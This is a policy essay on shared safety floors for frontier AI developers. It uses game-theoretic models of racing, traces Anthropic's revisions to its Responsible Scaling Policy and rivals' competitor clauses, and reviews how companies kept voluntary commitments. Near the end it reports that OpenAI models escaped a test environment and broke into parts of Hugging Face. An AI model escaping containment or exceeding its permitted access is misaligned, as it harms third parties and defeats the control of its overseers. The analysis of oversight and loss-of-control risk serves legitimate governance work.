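# Shared minimum safety rules for AI developers: industry standards, national law and international agreement

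## What a shared floor is and why competition creates demand for one

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, do scientific work and increasingly act on their own as "agents". The same abilities could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a developer could also lose control of what its system does.

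Much of the restraint on these companies is self-imposed. A frontier developer typically publishes a safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and sets out how it responds when it finds them, such as by adding safeguards or delaying a release. These promises are voluntary commitments, which no court or regulator can enforce as such. Companies sometimes make them jointly. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact under which each company is to have four layers of checks on its work, including outside assessors and a board that oversees safety independently. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

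A shared floor is a minimum safety requirement that applies to all competitors, who remain free to do more. It could come from an industry body that writes rules for its members. The Frontier Model Forum already has many of the right members, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how they share information. A floor could come from national law, or from a law with the reach of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report. Governments could also agree on a common minimum and each impose it on the companies in its territory.

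Industry standards, national law and international agreement can work together. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a framework among themselves at once, one that third parties could verify. The signatories, who had sponsored laws in New York, Illinois and California, presented the framework as an addition to state, federal and international action. They asked the companies first because they expected the technology to move faster than governments.

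### Floors, ceilings and pauses

A floor is the minimum care that every developer must take, such as testing whether its models could help with biological weapons. A ceiling is a maximum on capability, computing power or speed, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and it restricts careful companies as much as careless ones. A pause requires everyone to stop for a time.

Recent proposals combine floors, ceilings and pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He said that this does not mean halting training. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements. Three would form a floor: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in each company. The fourth, speed limits on recursive self-improvement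 (AI doing the work of building more capable AI), would be a ceiling. The fifth is pacing itself.

In practice, a floor can also act as a ceiling or include a pause. A rule that no model may be sold until it passes a test acts as a ceiling for any company whose model cannot pass. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that, when one model fails, all the developers pause while they investigate. In one version, the developers agree to this and a single auditor runs the tests; in another, the law requires it.

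Demand for common rules of some kind now comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks for the ability to slow AI development but not for a halt, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted the reply of Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) granted that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but said their proposals depend on mutual action because of competition. A small game shows how competition could have this effect even on companies that sincerely want to be careful.

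### Two companies and a choice

Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep or cut costly safeguards. The numbers below are what one company earns, depending on what its rival does. Only the order of the numbers and the gaps between them matter.

| | Rival keeps | Rival cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Company cuts | 4 | 2 |

If its rival keeps its safeguards, a company earns 4 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival cuts, the company earns 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. Cutting is better by one unit either way, so both companies cut and each earns 2, although each would have earned 3 had both kept their safeguards. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or misinformed. The same logic underlies competitive erosion, in which companies weaken their safety commitments because keeping them would mean falling behind rivals. Anthropic, for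 instance, has dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally.

A rule can change these payoffs by penalizing cutting. If the authority detects a cut with probability *q* and fines the company *p*, a company that cuts expects to lose *qp*. Cutting then yields 4 − *qp* if the rival keeps and 2 − *qp* if the rival cuts, while keeping yields 3 and 1. Keeping is better in both cases when *qp* exceeds 1. If the authority catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed 2; if it catches one in five, the fine must exceed 5. Poorer detection therefore requires larger fines, but a company can pay only a limited amount.

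When the rule works, neither company pays the penalty and both earn 3 instead of 2. So a company that cares only about profit can have good reason to ask for a law that exposes it to fines, provided its rival faces them too.

The incentives change if cutting could cause a disaster that ruins the market for both companies. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff from cutting alone to 2.5, even with the extra business, while the other three payoffs stay the same. A company whose rival keeps now does better to keep as well, earning 3 instead of 2.5, so both keeping is stable. Both cutting is also stable, because a company that keeps while its rival cuts still earns only 1.

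Each company's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to keep. Let *r* be that probability. Keeping is worth 3*r* + 1(1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*. Cutting is worth 2.5*r* + 2(1 − *r*), or 2 + 0.5*r*. Keeping is worth more only when *r* is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want to be careful, and would both gain from it, will therefore still cut if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to keep.

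Game theorists call the game in the table a prisoner's dilemma. The variant is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after a story about hunters who catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. The prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement because even a company certain that its rival will keep does better by cutting, which earns it 4. In the stag hunt the problem is trust, and good evidence about the rival can solve it without any penalty. Weak penalties also have more effect in the stag hunt. Each company there needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will keep, and an expected penalty of 0.5 lowers that to one-third. The same penalty changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

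### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out the general form of this argument. The three were then at OpenAI. Write *a* for what a company gets when both keep, *b* when it keeps alone, *c* when it cuts alone and *d* when both cut. It is rational to keep when

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b* > *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *d*.

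Their five conditions for cooperation are the five ways of tilting that inequality:

- High trust: each company is more confident that the other will keep (a higher *r*).
- Shared upside: mutual care is worth more (a higher *a*).
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it turns out to be the only careful one (a higher *b*).
- Low advantage: cutting while the rival keeps gains less (a lower *c*).
- Shared downside: the outcome in which both cut is worse for both (a lower *d*).

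Fines and liability for harm lower both *c* and *d*. Customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*. A company that shows more trust in its rival also gives the rival more reason to trust it, while showing suspicion gives the rival less.

Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety, even though they care a great deal about being first to market. The explanation they found most plausible is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have made companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. This raises the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept, which in effect creates a shared floor. They thought these forces were weaker in AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, regators have trouble measuring it, and much of the harm would fall on people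 who are neither customers nor shareholders. If AI companies agreed on a minimum of care, they would still compete on everything else.

### Competitors outside the floor

This assumes that the rule covers every company. If the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma binds only one of the two companies, that company keeps its safeguards and earns 1, while its rival cuts its own and earns 4. Without any rule, each would have earned 2. The partial floor thus leaves the complying company worse off than no floor would, and the uncovered competitor gains the most. The payoffs include only what the companies earn, so the public may still be safer with one careful company than with none. But the complying company has a motive to seek an exemption, lobby for repeal or leave. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a national rule could lead countries to compete for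 them by offering laxer rules.

In a stag hunt, the outsider doesn't need to be punished, because it too does best when everyone keeps. But the others have to believe it will keep, and they may have no way of seeing what it does. The more rivals a company has, the more it must trust each one. If it faces three that decide independently, and a single defector is enough to leave it with the payoff of 1, it must think each rival about 87 percent likely to keep before the chance that all three do so passes two-thirds. An outsider that believes the danger is small expects a payoff of 4 where the others expect 2.5, so it doesn't see the game as a stag hunt, and it cuts. If the others expect this, their best reply is to cut too.

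In the debate over AI, the outsider is usually China. The Next Web quoted the economist Christian Catalini's response to the employees' statement: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Axios described the same fear among American companies and policymakers in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It also noted that China's strongest models include open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once such a model is released, no company or government controls who runs it or with what safeguards.

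### More teams, and safety by degrees

In the two-company game, safety is all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. Any number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

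Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The paper calls *e* enmity, and it runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The added danger *ε* matters only in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

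With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity between the two teams brings their risk to zero. A higher *µ* also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more relative to corner-cutting.

All the teams end up at the same safety level, so they have taken on more risk, but each still has a one in *n* chance of winning, the same as if none had cut safety. A rule holding every team to a safety level of 0.9 would leave those odds unchanged and keep the risk of disaster to 10 percent.

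Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams at full enmity with *µ* = 2, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows either capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and about 42 percent when each knows both. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety that an ignorant leader lacks. When enmity and *µ* are both low, knowing only one's own capability can be riskier than knowing both, but knowing neither is always safest.

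### What such models leave out

Both papers acknowledge simplifications. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same level of enmity, ended the race at the first success, and did not model how teams reach the equilibrium. Askell and colleagues noted that real care comes in degrees, that a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and that rivals may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. They deliberately treated companies as pure profit-seekers, as a worst case. They also assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, but acknowledged that latecomers do better in many markets. Where that holds for AI, companies face less pressure to cut safety.

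The largest omission is that companies compete repeatedly, so one that cuts safety work today can expect its rivals to respond later. Askell and colleagues therefore thought that one-shot games tend to be too pessimistic. Sources also disagree about which game applies. Axios called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state does better to hold back if the other does, because the race itself is dangerous. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, minimum safety practices are easier to agree on than limits on capabilities.

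In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the answer depends on how dangerous the technology is. The paper models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g* below 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. Each firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at rate *β* with its rival's.

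This gives two thresholds for the disaster rate. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and joint restraint is not. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, joint restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. Between the two thresholds, either can last. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

Below the lower threshold, firms earn more by racing together than by holding back together. They therefore have no common interest in a floor, and any demand for one has to come from the people who would bear the harm. The middle range is a stag hunt. In one worked example from that range, with a disaster rate of 0.9, a firm with a slight lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is small, but enough to deter a firm from slowing down first.

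Information also has a different effect once firms can respond to each other. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new models for a while before releasing them, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm that cheated could build up a lead before its rival noticed. In the middle range, restraint can survive only up to a certain delay. Beyond that, each firm would still prefer joint restraint but would break it, so the problem becomes one of enforcement rather than trust. Armstrong and colleagues found knowledge dangerous because the teams in their model choose only once, and can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model is therefore the better guide for a floor that has to last.

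None of this shows how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers for a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of that setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

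Players facing 90 percent chose the unsafe option no less often than those facing 60 percent. The rival's last move predicted players' choices, but their own attitudes to risk did not. In the fullest version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this effect was weaker and was not clear in every version.

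These last analyses were not planned in advance. The setback in the game also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not test whether a danger shared by all players would have restrained them, as Fudenberg and Koh assume it would restrain firms. It does suggest that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the risk.

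## Have companies' own commitments held under competition?

Volunteers in a laboratory race took more risks when their rivals did. There is only a short record for judging whether AI companies behave the same way, since most of their safety promises date from 2023 or later. Anthropic is the most useful case because it made an early, explicit promise to stop and has logged every change to that promise since.

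### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place or pause. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

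Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe, unless the company had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, quote this description in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's promise to pause always allowed exceptions. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In October 2024 it added a broader exception in a footnote, which made the pause depend on rivals. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to admit how high the overall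 risk was and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund think many readers took the commitment as binding anyway, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

The footnote became the main principle in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

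Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and added two duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. It dropped the pause, and it now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

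That last change came as the threshold was getting close. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written in its policy log that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". In May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic had also amended that standard so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The company answered that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft by one of a few capable employees added little to it. That may well be right, but both times Anthropic relaxed a requirement shortly before it would have had to meet it.

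### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason for version 3.0 was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In the announcement that accompanied the policy, Anthropic (2026) added three specific problems. First, the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Second, the political climate had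 turned against regulation. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the missing safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them. It said this would have gone against the policy's purpose, and that it preferred to rewrite the policy before reaching those levels.

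Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, addressed the charge of a broken promise in a separate post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

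### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors' positions. This also depends on whether models are "highly capable", which in version 3.0 meant that they could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
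| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | It will match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

This is close to how a sensible player behaves in a stag hunt, cooperating only when it trusts the others to do the same. That trust is hard to establish, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If one rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, even though people wanted a pause commitment for exactly that case.

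Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says the company "would strongly consider" pausing even outside the listed situations. Anthropic used that freedom in November, when it announced a six-week delay, as reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's list of versions (2026).

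Version 3.4 also redefined "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, mainly because AI is doing the research, so that one year brings the progress that would otherwise take two. If capability by Anthropic's measure normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in the same time.

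Whether Anthropic has reached that point is disputed. In its August report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward the threshold not having been crossed.

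Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In a report dated the day before, it had stated that its newest model had not met the threshold. As Zinner notes, both can be true. But the two statements leave it unclear whether the promises in the appendix now apply, and Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, which matters for any promise tied to a threshold.

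### The critics' reply

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but object to how Anthropic responded to it. They argue that a pause would have been a costly, and therefore believable, signal of serious danger, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have that effect. If collective action is the problem, Anthropic should also have lobbied harder for regulation. And it could have made more commitments that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys a very capable model. Under the new policy, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

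They still came to a cautiously favorable view of the change. They thought Anthropic had two other options. It could have kept the promise and honored it, which would have meant falling behind, or kept the promise and used the exit, which would have given it a reason to play down whatever risk it was adding. They preferred an openly weaker promise to either, though they worried that other companies would copy the weakening without the added transparency.

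Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a harsher list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. They include Anthropic's abandoned promise to stop and a separate compliance document with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company's good practice pushes its rivals to match it, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

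That defense helps explain why a company might not keep a safety commitment, but it does less to justify breaking one. If staying at the frontier is part of how a company makes AI safer, any promise that could make it lose that position works against both its safety strategy and its revenue. Such a company will find it hard to keep even a sincere promise to pause.

### Competitor clauses elsewhere

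Other developers had made their safeguards depend on rivals well before version 3.0. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the safety frameworks that thirteen organizations had published by October 2025. At least six frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. The table gives the terms of three of these frameworks at that time.

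| Company | Trigger | What the company may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a model with high or critical capability in a dangerous area, without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Lower its own requirements in that area, if this does not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence that it has |
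| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | For example, its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Adjust the level of security it recommends for the model |
| Meta (February 2025) | A catastrophic scenario could happen without this particular model | Treat the model as below its "critical" threshold |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company's first framework, from 2023, had no such provision. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the argument that some measures benefit society only if the whole field applies them.

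Meta includes the comparison with rivals' models in its definition of danger. If a rival's model already makes a catastrophe possible, an equally dangerous model from Meta may never count as critical. In that case, Meta would not have to decide to lower a safeguard and then say so publicly, as OpenAI would. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### How small increases add up

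All these clauses rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. The intuition is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company achieves little by refusing. Williams and colleagues agree that measuring added risk is often sensible, but they doubt that rivals' models are the right baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

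The reasoning holds only if a company can tell what its rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own would leave total risk unchanged. Companies struggle to tell what even their own models can do. When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it was still unsure whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret, so an outsider is likely to underestimate them.

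Even with perfect information, total risk stays the same only under particular conditions. For deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if bad actors know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using two models together. Harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company with its own customers adds to them. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2 percent, and the two might also interact.

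Small increases in risk could also compound, even if every company judged its own contribution correctly. Suppose that existing models carry a 1 percent yearly risk of some catastrophe, and that each company allows itself to relax a safeguard if this raises the current total by no more than a tenth. The first company takes the risk to 1.1 percent. The next measures against that new total and takes it to 1.21 percent. Once five companies have each done this, the risk is 1.61 percent, and after three such rounds it is about 4.2 percent, even though every company has followed the rule.

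Williams and colleagues call this gradual version a "boiling frog" dynamic. The arithmetic depends on the baseline rising each time. If all five companies had to share a single allowance, measured against the original 1 percent, the total could not exceed 1.1 percent. But someone would have to track the total across the industry, which no single company can do.

The erosion can also be sudden, if one company drops its safeguards and the others invoke their clauses together. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can lower its own safeguards in such a case, but that limit drops whenever the least careful developer weakens its safeguards.

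### The White House commitments of 2023

Safety frameworks cover only the most severe risks. A broader test comes from eight promises that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. The companies agreed to:

- have people attack their models to find flaws, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model;
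- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- label AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
- research risks to society;
- work on major social problems.

Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original text. They searched for evidence that each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent.

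| Score (%) | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 83.3 | OpenAI |
| 80.0 | Anthropic |
| 76.7 | Google |
| 73.3 | Microsoft |
| 66.7 | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3 | IBM |
| 50.0 | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43.3 | Cohere |
| 36.7 | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3 | Apple |

(In one passage Wang and colleagues give Adobe 36.7 percent, but their averages work out only if it scored 50.)

The scores varied even more by promise. Labeling AI-generated content scored highest, at 92 percent, though half the companies made no audio or image models and met the promise by default. Those that did make them averaged 84 percent. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws averaged 34 percent. Protecting model weights scored lowest, at 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero. The results section gives 22.9 percent instead, which does not fit the individual scores. Every company belonged to some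 forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

A zero in this study means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had not agreed to publish any, except under the promise on public reporting. They may have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies kept their promises than that the companies broke them. Wang and colleagues also scored the companies at a single date, so the study cannot show whether the promises led them to do more or whether their efforts faded as competition grew.

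The six top scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other companies, even though several of them compete most directly to build the strongest models. They also have more money and face more scrutiny, and the White House wrote the promises with companies like them in mind, which may help explain their scores. Still, intense competition evidently did not stop them from doing and publishing the easier things on the list.

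### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues listed thirteen organizations, including ten of the sixteen. The six they did not list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic.

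These figures measure only whether a document exists. The promise not to build a model whose risks a company cannot control is much harder to keep, and closely resembles the one Anthropic removed from its policy in 2026.

### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic followed its original policy when it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections but applied them anyway, resolving the vagueness of its rule in favor of caution. Amodei has since listed strict biological filtering among the safety measures that cost the company commercially.

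Anthropic has also kept several promises to publish. In late 2025 it promised a report on the risk of sabotage by each significantly stronger model, and it released one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August, as version 3.0 required. Anthropic let METR, an outside reviewer with confidential access, publicly disagree with the company in its review of that report.

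Anthropic has also met some of its public goals early. It reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic itself judged that the system met the goal, which was to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined.

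It has also reported small failures. In the first year of the policy, it ran one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and did not design the tests in one area to provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged that these failures created minimal risk at most.

The race to the top also had some success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and some companies later added similar screening for biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require developers to publish such frameworks.

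A company could keep these promises and stay competitive even if its rivals made no such promises. Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. It gave up the promise that could have required it to stop while others continued. This fits the simple games' prediction that a company keeps its safeguards when being the only careful one puts it at little disadvantage.

### Why companies change their promises

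Competition is only one possible reason for a company to weaken or abandon a safety commitment. Others are that no law binds its rivals, that it has learned the rule was badly designed, and that a government has pressured it.

Bad design clearly explains some of the changes. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In 2026 it rewrote the threshold for automated research twice, explaining at length what was wrong with the earlier wording. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve outside reviewers, which a company seeking only more freedom would be unlikely to do. Bad design also explains part of the move away from the pause. Williams and Freund note that when crossing a threshold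 triggers very burdensome duties, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed it.

A vague threshold is a reason to write a better one, but it doesn't explain why a company would make its duty to stop depend on what its competitors do. The best explanation for that change is competition, which is also the explanation Anthropic gives. Anthropic was responding to competition it expected, since it said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI's 2025 clause likewise responds to something a rival might do.

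The record cannot show whether concern about safety or revenue mattered more to Anthropic. The company says it fears a world in which less careful companies lead, but a company that feared only for its revenue would have made the same change and might well have given the same reason.

The record also can't separate competition from the lack of regulation as explanations. The two largely overlap, because a law would help mainly by binding the rivals that a company fears. Rules in California, New York and the European Union already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but as Anthropic describes them, they required developers to write and publish frameworks. Their existence therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if a law had required every developer to stop at the same point.

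There is little evidence on whether government pressure contributed to Anthropic's rewritten policy. Anthropic complained of an anti-regulatory climate, meaning that the government did too little. Amodei lists a clash with the US Department of War among the things that hurt Anthropic commercially, but this neither establishes nor rules out a link between that conflict and the rewritten policy.

Better evidence could come from a commitment in Anthropic's appendix. If competitors convincingly showed that their most capable models were safe, Anthropic would have to match them and delay until it had. A refusal would then be hard to blame on careless rivals.

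## The case for letting each company set its own standards

The case for letting each company set its own standards is that the people who build a model know it best, so they should decide how to make it safe. Nobody yet knows which precautions work best, so on this view different companies should try different methods. The freedom that let Anthropic drop its promise to pause also lets a developer correct a bad rule within weeks, while a law that requires the wrong precaution may go uncorrected for years.

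### Knowledge and speed

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is a good example. In July its models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system that was already running.

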